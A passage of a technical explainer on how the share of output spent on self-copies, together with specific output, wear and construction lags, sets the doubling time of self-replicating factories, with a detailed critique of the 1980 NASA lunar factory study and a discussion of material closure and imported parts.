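# Self-replicating factories: how much of their output must go into copies, and how fast they double

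## How the share of output spent on copying sets the doubling time

A self-replicating factory is a production system that makes more machinery like its own as well as goods for use elsewhere. Engineers have studied such factories mostly for the Moon and other places where importing equipment is expensive. Economists have asked how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work of building machines. In both fields, the speed of growth depends on how output is divided between new factory and goods for use elsewhere, because only the new factory increases later output.

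A self-replicating factory might consist of a quarry, a smelter, a machine shop, an assembly hall full of robots and a field of solar panels, weighing 1,000 tons in total and making 1,000 tons of finished goods a year. Some of these goods are excavators, furnaces, lathes, robots and panels that expand the factory or replace worn equipment. The rest, such as girders and cable, go to customers. If the factory keeps half of its output and 5% of its equipment wears out each year, it gains 450 tons a year at first (500 tons kept minus 50 tons worn out). The gain rises as the factory grows, so it doubles in about a year and a half. If it keeps only a fifth of its output, doubling takes more than four and a half years. If it keeps a twentieth, it never doubles, because the new equipment only replaces what wears out.

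Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, list several things such a machine system can do. Production turns useful inputs into useful outputs and leaves the machine unchanged. Replication makes a complete physical copy of the machine. Growth adds mass to the original machine while keeping its design, and repair replaces or rearranges parts without changing the machine's mass, its complexity or the number of machines. They also list evolution, a change in the design, which plays no part in the doubling-time calculation. Replication and growth have nearly the same effect on that calculation because both add capacity, while repair uses output without adding capacity. The replication fraction, f, covers all three, since it is the share of output that goes into new factory and into replacing worn parts. The remaining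 share, 1 − f, is product.

John von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, outlined the logic of a machine that builds copies of itself. It sits in a reservoir of elementary parts and has three components: a constructor that builds any machine whose description it receives, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller that runs the other two in order, puts the copied description into the new machine and releases it. Given a description of itself, the machine produces a full duplicate, instructions included. The description need not contain a description of itself, which would lead to an infinite regress, because the machine follows it once and copies it once. Von Neumann added that if the description also covers some other device, F, the machine will build F as well as reproduce itself. Taylor and Dorin, in *From Idea to Reality*, stress that he wanted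 a machine that does useful work besides reproducing, which they call a maker-replicator. His outline shows that one machine can make both itself and F, but does not specify how long a copy takes or how much of the machine's effort goes to copying and how much to F.

### The growth equation

To put a clock on it takes two more quantities. Specific output, q, is how much the factory makes in a year divided by its own size, so the 1,000-ton site making 1,000 tons a year has q = 1. Depreciation, d, is the share of the factory that wears out each year. A factory of size K then adds fqK of machinery a year and loses dK, and dividing the difference by K gives the growth rate:

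g = fq − d

A factory that grows at a steady rate g doubles in a time of 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The rate g is continuous, like interest that compounds at every moment, so a factory with g = 0.95 per year grows to about 2.6 times its original size in a year.

The replication time is the time one factory needs to build one complete copy of itself when it makes nothing else. Ignoring wear, it equals 1/q. The lunar factory in the NASA study has a replication time of one year, because the team assumed a 100-ton seed (the smallest starting set of machines from which the whole can grow) and an output of 100 tons a year. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall points out in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* that a machine that builds twice as fast but is twice as complex grows no faster.

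Setting g to zero gives the break-even fraction, d/q. Below it the factory shrinks, however good its machines are, because it replaces less than it wears out. Solving for f instead gives the fraction that a chosen growth rate requires:

f = (g + d)/q

For the 1,000-ton site, with q = 1 and d = 0.05 per year, the equation gives these results:

| Replication fraction f (by mass) | Growth rate g, per year | Doubling time | Product in the first year, at the starting rate |
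|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 years | none |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 500 tons |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 4.6 years | 800 tons |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 13.9 years | 900 tons |
| 0.05 | 0 | never | 950 tons |
| 0 | −0.05 | halves in 13.9 years | 1,000 tons |

The doubling time depends on how far f is above break-even, so halving f lengthens it more when f is already low. Cutting f from 1 to 0.5 adds about ten months to the doubling time, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds more than nine years. A factory must devote 12% of its output to copying to double every ten years, 19% to double every five years, 40% to double every two years, and 74% to double every year.

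Whoever runs the site chooses the replication fraction f and can change it from month to month by sending more or fewer panels to the next plot, at least where the same machines can make both copies and other goods. Specific output q and depreciation depend on the machinery, so changing them means building different machines or running the existing ones differently. Together they determine how fast the factory grows at any given f. With q = 4 and the same 5% wear, a factory that spends a fifth of its output on copies doubles in 11 months. With q = 0.25, that fifth is only enough to replace what wears out, and the factory needs three and a half years to double even if it makes nothing but copies.

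Equipment typically wears out at 10–20% a year and structures at 2–4%, according to the US national accounts. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (Binder 2026) uses wear rates from these accounts to estimate how fast a fully automated US economy could grow. For a factory with q = 1 that puts all its output into copying, raising the wear rate d from 0.05 to 0.15 lengthens the doubling time only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.82 years. If the factory puts a fifth of its output into copying (f = 0.2), the same change lengthens the doubling time from 4.6 to 13.9 years.

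The cause of wear also matters. Structures and pipelines decay mainly through weather and corrosion, Binder notes, whereas machines with moving parts wear roughly in proportion to what they produce, and part of the depreciation in national accounts is obsolescence, which involves no physical wear. Suppose the site doubles its working hours, so that q rises from 1 to 2. If its wear comes from the weather, d stays at 0.05 and the break-even fraction falls from 5% to 2.5%. If its wear comes from use, d doubles along with q and the break-even fraction stays at 5%. Longer hours speed up growth in both cases.

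### When the equation holds

Economists call this relation the AK model, in which output equals a constant, A, times capital, K. The textbook *Economic Growth Models* (Lebre de Freitas, 2024) gives the growth rate of income per head as the saving rate times A, minus the rates of depreciation and population growth. The saving rate corresponds to f, and A to q. The textbook's graph shows the investment needed to keep capital per worker constant as a "break-even investment line", and growth continues as long as saving stays above it.

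The strong assumption is that q stays the same as the factory grows. This requires the tenth plot to work as well as the first, with ore as rich, energy as plentiful and as many workers to run it. With a constant q, a higher f raises the growth rate permanently. In the more usual Solow model, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before, so a higher saving rate speeds up growth only for a while, though it leaves income at a higher level.

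Ordinary factories cannot keep increasing output by adding machines alone, because they also need workers. In the Harrod–Domar model, an older relative of the AK model, machines and workers cannot substitute for each other. Lebre de Freitas gives an example in which each unit of output needs one unit of capital and two workers, and the economy has eight workers. With one unit of capital, output is 1 and six workers are idle. Doubling the capital doubles output, and doubling it again brings output to 4 and employs all eight workers, after which more machines add nothing. A factory that builds its own robots avoids this limit because its labour grows along with everything else. This is the main reason for applying a constant q to automated production even though economists distrust it elsewhere.

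The Harrod–Domar equation's record in development aid gives some cause for distrust. The World Bank and other lenders long used it to work out how much investment a poor country needed to reach a target growth rate. In the textbook's example, a country has three units of capital for each unit of yearly output (q = 1/3), wear of 4% and population growth of 2%, and wants income per head to rise by 2% a year. It needs total growth of 4%, so it must invest f = (0.04 + 0.04) × 3, or 24% of GDP. If it saves 15%, foreign aid is supposed to fill the "financing gap" of 9%. The economist William Easterly tested this in 1999 on 146 countries for 1950–1992 and, as Lebre de Freitas reports, found no robust positive linear relationship between aid and growth. His result suggests caution about assuming that q is constant or that the money becomes working capital, but it does not refute the equation, which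 follows from its definitions when both assumptions hold.

### Whole copies and parts that work at once

The growth equation assumes that every new lathe and furnace starts work as soon as it is finished. If the parts of a copy can't be used until the whole copy is complete, then with q = 1, f = 1 and no wear, the number of factories doubles every year. For the same machinery, the growth equation gives a doubling time of 0.69 years.

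Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, explain the difference by dividing the year into segments. If the factory can put half a copy to work at mid-year, then by the end of the year it has finished the other half, and the half that started early has built a further quarter, for a total of 2.25 factories. With thirds the total is 2.37, and with quarters 2.44. As the segments shrink, the total approaches 2.718, the number e. Money at 100% annual interest grows the same way, doubling in a year if the bank credits the interest once and growing 2.718-fold if it compounds continuously. A factory that puts parts to work as soon as they are built is therefore 1.36 times as large after one replication time as one that waits for whole copies, and 463 times as large after 20.

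How much of this gain a real factory could get depends on its layout. Freitas and Merkle, writing about molecular-scale manufacturing, note that a general-purpose robot arm can start on whatever job comes next, while a special-purpose mill can't work until its companion mills are finished and connected. On the 1,000-ton site, an extra excavator helps on its first day if the smelter can take more ore, but a new smelter doesn't help until it has a power supply. Most designs would have a doubling time between 0.69 years and one year.

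Factories can also approach the faster rate while building only whole copies, if they cooperate. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a case in which all existing factories work together on the next one. A single factory takes a year to build the second, two take half a year to build the third, and three take a third of a year to build the fourth. The first doubling takes a full year, but going from two factories to four takes 0.83 years and from four to eight 0.76, and the doubling time settles towards 0.69 years as the numbers grow. However, once there are a hundred factories, all of them must be able to work on one building site without getting in each other's way.

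Building several copies at the same time slows growth. If a factory builds three copies side by side and they all start working after three years, the total quadruples in three years. That is a doubling time of 1.5 years, compared with one year if each copy is finished before the next is started. Freitas and Merkle conclude that when building time rises in proportion to the number of copies, finishing them one at a time is fastest. Growth also slows if a new copy needs time to mature before it can build anything. With one period to build and one to mature, the population follows the Fibonacci numbers and doubles every 1.44 periods.

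### Construction lags

Maturing is one case of a more general delay, the construction lag L, which is the time from committing material to new capacity until that capacity starts producing. It covers transport, installation, curing concrete and test runs.

With a lag, the capacity that enters service today comes from output of L years ago, when the factory was smaller. In steady growth at rate g it was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). Leaving wear aside, the growth equation becomes:

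g = fq·exp(−gL)

The growth rate now appears on both sides of the equation, because a delay slows growth more when growth is faster, so it has to be found by trial and error. For f = q = 1 and a half-year lag, a guess of g = 0.70 gives exp(−0.35), which is also about 0.70. The doubling time is then 0.99 years, up from 0.69 without a lag. A one-year lag makes it 1.22 years.

L is shorter than the construction time because, as Binder points out, construction takes in material gradually. In a six-month build, the first steel waits six months and the last fittings hardly wait at all, so the average wait is about three months. This also explains why the factory that must finish whole copies doubles in one year. Its material waits half a year on average, and the lag equation with L = 0.5 gives a doubling time of almost exactly one year.

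Once the lag is long compared with the doubling time, better machinery shortens the doubling time only slightly. The table gives doubling times in years for a factory that puts all its output into copying (f = 1) and has no wear.

| Construction lag L | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.69 | 0.069 | 0.0069 |
| 0.5 years | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 1 year | 1.22 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 years | 1.63 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

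Without a lag, a hundredfold rise in q cuts the doubling time a hundredfold, to two and a half days. With a one-year lag it cuts it only sixfold. Taking logarithms of the lag equation shows why:

gL + ln(gL) = ln(fqL)

When gL is large, the second term is much smaller than gL, so g rises roughly with the logarithm of fq. Multiplying specific output by ten adds at most 2.3/L to the growth rate. Shortening the lag then increases growth far more than speeding up the machines does.

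The replication fraction appears in the same place as q in the equation, so delays weaken its effect too. With no lag, a factory with q = 10 takes twice as long to double if half its output goes to product instead of copies. With a one-year lag, the same change lengthens the doubling time only from 0.40 to 0.52 years. A factory already slowed by delays can therefore deliver a lot of product with only a modest loss of growth.

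Wear subtracts d from the right-hand side, if replacement parts have the same lag as new ones. The fraction needed for a chosen growth rate is then (g + d)·exp(gL)/q. At zero growth the exponential equals 1, so a lag does not change the break-even fraction. Above break-even, a lag raises the required fraction and can push it past 100%, which makes the target impossible. With q = 1 and d = 0.05, doubling every year takes 74% of output without a lag, 88% with a three-month lag, and would take 105% with a six-month lag.

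All these figures describe steady growth, but a factory with a lag does not grow steadily at first. If it begins as a single seed with a one-year lag, nothing new comes into service during the first year. *Endogenous growth and time-to-build* (Bambi, 2008) proves that the AK model with such a delay has exactly one steady growth path, which the economy approaches in oscillations. In a whole economy, every good has its own lag, which complicates the calculation.

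### A share of what?

"Half of output goes into copying" can describe quite different factories, because output has several meanings. In national statistics, gross output is everything that every industry sells. Value added is gross output minus the materials and services each industry buys from the others, and GDP is the sum of value added across industries. Both gross output and value added can be measured before or after subtracting wear.

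Suppose the example site's machinery and buildings are worth $100 million. In a year the site makes finished goods worth $100 million and buys nothing from outside, so its value added is also $100 million. Its quarry, smelter and machine shop pass ore, metal and parts worth another $100 million to one another, which brings gross output to $200 million. Machinery worth $50 million goes into expansion and replacement, and $5 million of that only makes up for wear.

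| Denominator | Amount | Share spent on copying | Growth calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross output | $200 million | 25% | 0.25 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| Value added (GDP) | $100 million | 50% | 0.50 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| Output net of wear | $95 million | 47% (net additions only) | 0.474 × 0.95 = 0.45 |

All three percentages are correct and describe the same factory, which doubles in 1.5 years. Errors come from mixing the rows. Someone who multiplies the 25% share of gross output by the q of 1 that belongs to value added gets a growth rate of 0.20 and a doubling time of 3.5 years. The maximum share also depends on the measure used. This factory could put up to 100% of its value added into copying, but no more than 50% of its gross output, because the other half consists of materials it uses up in production.

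The percentage also depends on the unit of account. Suppose machinery is worth $20,000 a ton and girders $2,000 a ton, and the site makes 500 tons of each. Copying then takes 50% of its output by mass and 91% by monetary value. Measured in money, the site's specific output also depends on its managers' choices as well as its technology, because it falls when they make more girders and fewer machines. Counting in mass avoids that problem but treats a ton of girders and a ton of robots as equal work for the factory. If girders are much quicker to make, giving up 100 tons of robots would free capacity for far more than 100 tons of girders.

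## The 1980 NASA study of a self-replicating lunar factory

The lunar factory with a one-year replication time came from a ten-week summer study that NASA held at the University of Santa Clara, California, in 1980. Freitas and Merkle trace the study to a workshop at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in June 1979, where NASA's advisory council looked for bolder long-range plans. One working group there concluded that large projects in space cost too much mainly because rockets had to carry up every finished machine. A 100-ton package of machines that built more machines from lunar soil might avoid that cost.

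Robert Frosch, the head of NASA, spent most of the workshop with this group. In a speech in San Francisco that September, he said that a 100-ton set of lunar machines, copying itself for 20 years, could apparently grow into an industry able to make 20 billion pounds (about 9 million metric tons) of aluminium a year. Frosch gave no doubling time, but if a ton of machinery makes a ton of aluminium a year, capacity has to grow about 90,000-fold in 20 years, doubling every 1.2 years. The forecast was not based on an engineering design. *Omni* magazine reported that the speech had embarrassed some NASA officials, who said privately that the agency had no detailed plan for such robots.

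The leaders of the 1980 study had informally decided to avoid full self-replication because it was controversial. In the third week Frosch joined the discussions and insisted that somebody take it up. Rodger Cliff, Robert Freitas, Richard Laing and Georg von Tiesenhausen then left a team working on lunar materials to form their own. Three of them had already published on replicating machines. Freitas later edited the proceedings and co-wrote the history of the study, so this account comes from a participant.

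The team's *Conclusions and Recommendations* urged NASA to begin a laboratory demonstration immediately and to have a factory running on the Moon early in the 21st century. In the first phase of the demonstration, a robot arm would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would then build another. In later phases, the robots would also make other goods, then make their own parts from metal bars and sheets, and finally start from ore. After the change of administration in 1981, NASA's new leaders chose not to fund the plan. Von Tiesenhausen's proposal for a follow-up study also came to nothing, according to Freitas and Merkle. The study's figures are therefore calculations that have not been checked against a working machine.

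### Separate copies or a growing disk

The team produced two designs. In von Tiesenhausen's, the factory builds separate copies of itself. One plant turns soil into bars, sheets and castings, and a second plant makes these into parts. Parts for new factories go to one depot, where a "universal constructor" (a fixed station with a fleet of mobile building machines) collects them and builds a complete duplicate. Parts for goods go to a different depot and then to an assembly hall.

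In this layout, the share of parts that goes to the constructor's depot approximates the replication fraction but is too low. Each factory also makes the solar panels that its copies will need, and Freitas and Gilbreath have those panels leave with the ordinary products. The panels are a substantial item, since the design needs power in the gigawatt range and tens of square kilometres of solar cells.

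Freitas's design, the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF), is a single factory that grows outward. It starts as a 100-ton seed on a round platform 120 metres across and adds machinery at the edge. None of its machines can copy itself, but together they can make every type of machine in the factory. A new furnace or robot can therefore start work before a whole second factory is complete, as long as the chemical, fabrication and assembly sections grow in step. The LMF can also build complete new seeds and send them to other sites, for instance when the local soil runs out.

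During the study, the team noticed that the two designs were converging. Both need materials processing, fabrication and assembly, and both grow exponentially. But the team's detailed mass and power budget is for the LMF.

### From soil to new machinery

The seed lands as a single package, and its robots take a year of working time to unpack it. They first build a platform for the machinery. Five paving robots, each with a pair of mirrors 5.4 metres wide, focus sunlight on levelled soil and melt it into basalt slabs one metre square and 3 centimetres thick. According to *LMF Paving Robot Subsystem*, an appendix to the study, each robot makes about six slabs a day. The platform needs about 10,000 slabs, which together weigh more than 800 tons, at least eight times as much as the machinery that will stand on them. The team left the platform out of the factory's mass, so the figure of "100 tons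 a year" counts only machinery.

Mining robots, which are modified front loaders, dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory and carry it to input hoppers. On the way back they carry slag and dump it as landfill on the pit's inner edge, so the factory can later expand over it. One 100-ton copy requires about 4,000 tons of soil.

In the chemical section, magnets can pull out the free iron, which makes up about half a percent of the soil. To isolate a particular mineral, the plant suspends powdered soil in a liquid whose acidity leaves that mineral's grains uncharged, then applies a voltage to sweep the other grains away. Hydrofluoric acid then converts the metal oxides and silica to fluorine compounds. The compound formed from silica leaves as a gas, and further steps separate the salts of calcium, aluminium, iron, magnesium and titanium. Sodium reduces the salts to metal, and the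 plant recycles the sodium. The team designed the factory around only 18 elements because it estimated that a factory able to extract all 84 in common industrial use would need 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

The fabrication section casts most parts. A robot makes moulds, furnaces melt basalt and metal, and lasers finish the pieces that need close tolerances. The section also draws aluminium wire, insulates it with spun basalt, and makes its own chips. Finished parts go to a warehouse. Assembly robots take the parts they need from there, build subassemblies and inspect them. Mobile robots then carry the subassemblies to the edge of the platform and assemble them into new machinery, or use them for repairs.

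A canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the floor covers the whole platform and expands with it. At about 150 watts per square metre, a canopy with a 60-metre radius supplies 1.7 megawatts (MW). It supplies nothing during the two-week lunar night. The team listed several ways to store power or bring it in but did not explore them in depth, so in *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply* the factory goes on standby every night. Replication, which needs one year of working time, therefore takes two calendar years.

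### The mass and power budget

The team estimated how much each part of the seed would have to weigh, and how much power it would draw, for the seed to make 100 tons of its own components in a working year. The table gives the estimates in metric tons, with the assembly items added together.

| Part of the seed | Mass, tons | Power, kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1.0 | not given |
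| Paving robots | 12.0 | up to 10, outside the total |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | up to 10, outside the total |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | 380–11,000 |
| Fabrication | 0.14–20.4 | 0.27–345 |
| Assembly, warehouse and vehicles | 6.1–7.2 | 56–76 |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 |
| Solar canopy | 22.0 | supplies 1,700 |
| Total | 63–146 | 470–11,500 |

The 100-ton seed mass and one-year replication time did not come from this budget. Freitas and Merkle describe both as assumptions in a later book. Freitas and Gilbreath call the mass an "intermediate trial value" and give several reasons for it. It was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Earlier estimates ran from 15–107 tons for partly self-replicating lunar factories to 433 tons for a seed on an interstellar probe. Some equipment could not shrink much further, since the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a ton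 and the seed carries two of 1.25 tons each. Frosch and others had also been using the figure in public, so it came partly from the discussions that led to the study. For the replication time, the proceedings say only that one year seemed appropriate "for reasons similar to the above".

The one-year target determined how large the machines had to be. *LMF Mining Robots* shows the calculation for the loaders. To deliver 4,000 tons of soil in a year, they must move 0.127 kilograms a second. A round trip of 40 kilometres at 10 kilometres an hour takes eight hours if half the time is set aside for repairs and other jobs, so the loaders must together carry about 3.7 tons per cycle. The team multiplied this by 1.2, because a loader must weigh more than its load to avoid tipping over, and got 4.4 tons of robots. A factory that copies itself in six months would need 8.8 tons. The size of the paving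 fleet also depends on the need to finish the platform within a year.

Such a calculation can't yield a replication time, but it can show that an assumed one is impossible. If the machines needed to make 100 tons a year had weighed 1,000 tons, a 100-ton seed could not have copied itself in a year. Their estimated mass was between 63 and 146 tons, a range that includes 100. The factory's specific output is therefore between 0.7 and 1.6 times its own mass per working year. If the machinery scales in proportion to its output, the replication time is between 0.63 and 1.46 working years, or about 1.3 to 2.9 calendar years. This range is the closest the study comes to a calculated replication time.

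The upper end of the range is probably too optimistic, because the canopy weighs 22 tons in both the light and the heavy version of the seed. That canopy supplies 1.7 MW, but the heavy version needs 11.5 MW. At the team's figure of 8 kilograms of solar panels per kilowatt, the heavy version would need 92 tons of panels, compared with 13.6 tons in the budget. The added panels would bring the seed to about 224 tons and its replication time to 2.2 working years, not counting the extra platform that the larger canopy would cover.

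At the lower end, two errors partly cancel. The 137 kilograms for fabrication cannot include the chip plant, which the budget lists separately at 3 tons. Freitas and Merkle, citing another part of the proceedings, put the plant at 7 tons. But a factory that draws only 0.47 MW could run with about 10 tons less solar panel.

The chemical plant accounts for about three quarters of the uncertainty in mass and nearly all of the uncertainty in power. Knowing more precisely how much soil a ton of acid-leach equipment can process in a year would improve the estimate of replication time more than any amount of work on the robots.

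The check shows that machines of roughly this mass could handle enough material to make a copy in one year if they ran as planned, but not that they would run that way for a year without people to clear jams and fix breakdowns. *LMF Mining Robots* says that the loaders' camera arm needed artificial intelligence beyond the state of the art in 1980. W. David Carrier, the engineer whose mining system the team adapted, doubted that a front loader could work automatically at all, though the team disagreed. The check also does not cover whether the factory could make every one of its own parts. The team thought it had shown feasibility "at least tentatively" and called its component figures "only crude estimates".

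### The growth table

From the trial values the team calculated how the factory would multiply. These are some of the rows of its table, where T is working years since landing and a unit is 100 tons of factory:

| Calendar years | T | Units, simple doubling | Output, tons a year | Units, "fast exponential" | Output, tons a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 4 | 400 |
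| 10 | 5 | 16 | 1,600 | 83 | 8,300 |
| 20 | 10 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 | 1,236,700 |
| 24 | 12 | 2,048 | 204,800 | 91,380 | 9,138,000 |
| 36 | 18 | 131,072 | 13,107,200 | 36,865,517 | 3,686,551,700 |
| 40 | 20 | 524,288 | 52,428,800 | 272,401,372 | 27,240,137,200 |

Under simple doubling, each unit builds a copy of itself alone in one working year. The number of units N after T years follows from T = 1 + log₂N, where the 1 is the year spent unpacking the seed. The "fast exponential" column assumes that all existing units build the next one together, so T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

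For large N, that sum is very close to the natural logarithm of N plus 0.577, a number known as Euler's constant. Turning this round gives:

N ≈ exp(T − 0.577)

At T = 10 the formula gives 12,367, the same as the table. Capacity then doubles every 0.69 working years, or 1.4 calendar years, as it does with continuous compounding. The 0.577 reflects the slow start, when few units share the work of building a whole copy. Because of this slow start, the factory is 56% of the size that continuous compounding from a single seed would give.

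The table and the text around it contain several slips:

- The printed formula for output, P = 100 log₂N, gives 900 tons a year for 512 units. The table has 51,200 tons, which is right, because each unit makes 100 tons a year and the formula should be P = 100N.
- The text promises about a million tons a year "in just 10 years" and more than 4 billion tons after 18. These are working years, so the calendar figures are 20 and 36 years. The table's entry for T = 18 is also 3.7 billion tons, not over 4 billion.
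- The "fast exponential" column leaves out the year of unpacking, which the simple column includes. With that year put back, each fast entry moves down by one working year, and output at T = 10 falls from 1.24 million tons to about 455,000.

The last slip overstates the benefit of cooperation. The table shows 24 times as many units with cooperation as without it at T = 10, but the ratio is about 9 when both cases include the unpacking year.

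Even the uncorrected fast column is slower than Frosch's forecast of 20 years. It reaches 9 million tons a year 24 calendar years after landing, or 26 with the unpacking year restored, and simple doubling takes about 35. The comparison is loose, since Frosch's figure is for aluminium and the table's figures are for factory parts, but at the study's own growth rates the factory meets his forecast only if it also works through the lunar night.

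The forecast for 18 working years holds only if the factory grows "without diversion to production". For 36 calendar years, every unit would only make more factory, and none would produce goods for delivery. Both columns also leave out wear. If 15% of the machinery wears out each working year and must be replaced, the growth rate falls from 1 to 0.85, and ten working years of growth leave about 2,800 units instead of 12,367.

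Specific output would also have to stay constant while the factory grows by a factor of millions. In a paper written for the study, Taneja and Walsh argued that units packed side by side on a flat surface can multiply exponentially only for as many generations as each unit has sides. After that, the inner units have no free edge to build on, and growth becomes quadratic. The team answered that a factory can keep its interior supplied through transport corridors. In the LMF, these corridors are wedges that widen towards the edge, so their area grows in proportion to the factory's.

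Corridors keep the interior open but do not shorten the trip to the pit, which the team assumed to be 20 kilometres out. A single disk of 12,367 units has a radius of only 6.7 kilometres, but the disk reaches the pit at about 110,000 units, soon after T = 12. From then on, the hauling distance must grow roughly with the square root of the number of units. The 37 million units at T = 18 would form a disk 364 kilometres in radius. With trips 18 times as long, each 100-ton unit would need about 80 tons of loaders instead of 4.4. Sending new seeds to separate sites avoids these longer trips, so the table's later rows fit separate factories better than one growing disk.

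A factory that delivers goods from the beginning grows far more slowly than either column shows. If half of its output by mass goes to product (f = 0.5), each copy takes twice as long, so the factory grows only as much in ten working years as it would in five if all its output went into copies. In the fast column, that leaves it with 83 units (the row for T = 5) instead of 12,367. The table below applies the same change to the other cases.

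| Position at T = 10 | Everything goes into copies | Half goes into copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, as printed | 12,367 units, 1,236,700 tons a year | 83 units, 8,300 tons a year |
| Fast, with the unpacking year | about 4,550 units, 455,000 tons a year | 51 units, 5,100 tons a year |
| Simple doubling, with the unpacking year | 512 units, 51,200 tons a year | 16 units, 1,600 tons a year |

Halving the share of output that goes into copies thus cuts the factory's size after ten working years by a factor of 149 in the printed fast case and by a factor of 32 under simple doubling. The tonnages are total output, so the factory with 83 units makes 4,150 tons of goods and 4,150 tons of new machinery a year. Over the ten years it makes about 8,300 tons of goods in total, because an even split yields a ton of goods for each ton of new factory.

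## Parts, materials and energy the factory must supply to itself

The growth table for the lunar factory assumes that the factory can make every part of itself from lunar soil and sunlight. Engineers call the degree to which a factory can do this its closure. A factory that makes everything except one type of bearing cannot finish a copy until somebody delivers the bearings, however fast the rest of it runs.

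Freitas and Gilbreath divide closure into matter, energy and information. Matter closure means the factory can mine, refine, shape and assemble everything it is made of. Energy closure means it generates enough power, in a usable form, to do this work, and information closure means it controls the work without outside help. A factory can have one kind without the others. If operators on Earth steered the lunar robots by radio, the factory could still copy all its machinery, but it would need more operators as the number of robots grew.

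### Finding and filling the gaps

Designers can fill a gap by adding a machine, but the new machine has parts of its own, and making those may take further machines. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the parts list stays finite if making each part requires, on average, less than one new part, and otherwise never ends. With an average of 0.5, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 2,000 (1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on). With an average of 0.9, it grows to 10,000.

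Industry on Earth shows that a closed set of machines exists. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's argument that the factories of the United States, taken together, can evidently produce more factories, since nothing else could have produced the existing ones. They count a system that produces all of its own structure as self-replicating whether people or computers control it, in reply to critics who object that factories depend on human workers, whom they do not make. That seems a fair use of the word, but the example is a national economy, and closure is much harder to achieve with a 100-ton seed. Freitas and Zachary say that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

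The NASA team proposed a procedure for reaching closure. Designers list everything in a trial design and go through eleven functions, including assembly, machining, mining, transport, repair, computer control and power supply. For each function, they check whether the factory can handle every kind of item it contains, then whether it can handle enough of each, and then whether it is fast enough. If it can't handle every kind or enough of each, they add machines and check those too. If it is too slow, they change the machines or allow more time for replication. Once the design is closed, they go through it again to remove surplus capacity.

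The replication time therefore depends partly on this procedure, and designers may have to revise a target of one year. Freitas and Merkle compare the procedure to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters, where each corrected number changes the letters to be counted. The NASA team called it workable in theory but cumbersome.

### How much has to come from outside

The "Tukey ratio" measures a factory's remaining dependence on outside supplies. Freitas and Gilbreath define it as the mass of those supplies divided by the mass of all inputs needed for replication, so a fully closed factory has a ratio of zero. (The original version was the inverse.) The ratio depends on what counts as an input. If a 100-ton copy contains 4 tons of imported parts, the ratio is 4% when the inputs are finished parts, but 0.1% when they are the imports plus the 4,000 tons of soil that the factory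 digs up. The figures below use finished mass, so the ratio equals one minus closure.

Several studies of space manufacturing from 1979 and 1980 estimated that 90–96% closure was attainable. Freitas and Gilbreath report that these estimates covered "specific nonreplicating production applications", meaning plants that make some other product. Friedman mentions one example, the manufacture of solar cells on the Moon. A plant can make 96% of a solar cell from local material without being able to make any of its own furnaces, so the estimates do not establish 96% closure for a factory that copies itself. The same caution applies to Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which Freitas and Merkle cite for its nearly complete closure in making cars. The complex turned ore, timber and coal, brought in by Ford's ships and barges, into finished cars, but a second River Rouge would also have needed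 blast furnaces and presses.

Engineers call the remaining 4–10% vitamin parts, by analogy with the compounds that animals need but cannot make. Typical examples are microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little and are hard to manufacture.

The NASA team made its own calculation for raw materials. For each chemical element n it worked out an extraction ratio, the mass of soil that the factory must process to get enough of that element for one kilogram of factory:

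Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93%. If the plant extracts all the elements from the same soil one after another, the element that is scarcest relative to need determines how much soil the factory must dig.

Extracting even one scarce element can require much more equipment. Lunar mare soil, for example, contains about 14 parts per million of copper. If copper made up 1% of the factory, a 100-ton copy would require about 75,000 tons of soil. At the rates assumed for the NASA design, moving that much soil in a year would take about 80 tons of loaders instead of 4.4. The extra loaders would nearly double the factory's mass and cut its specific output almost in half. Importing the copper instead would take one ton per copy.

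In the team's calculation, a factory using the 84 elements found in American industry needs 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory for full closure. One using the 28 elements in an average of American consumption needs 1,631, and one using the 18 elements of the lunar design needs only 45. For all three, 90% closure takes between 2 and 14 kilograms. Going from 90% to full closure multiplies the soil needed by 10 to 1,000, so the team suggested that importing 5–10% might be cheaper. The calculation covers only chemical elements, and a factory with enough silicon may still be unable to make chips.

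A newer lunar design in *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) likewise starts with a list of materials available on the Moon, then moves on to purification and 3D printing.

### Growth that depends on imports

At 96% closure, each 100-ton copy needs 4 tons of imported vitamin parts. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, so the 1,023 copies need about 4,100 tons of imports. Sending all their machinery from Earth would take 102,300 tons, 25 times as much. But the imports have to grow as fast as the factory does. If it doubles every year, it needs 4 tons in the first year and 2,048 tons in the tenth.

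Suppose instead that rockets deliver a fixed I tons a year. Writing c for closure by mass, the factory can then add at most

I / (1 − c)

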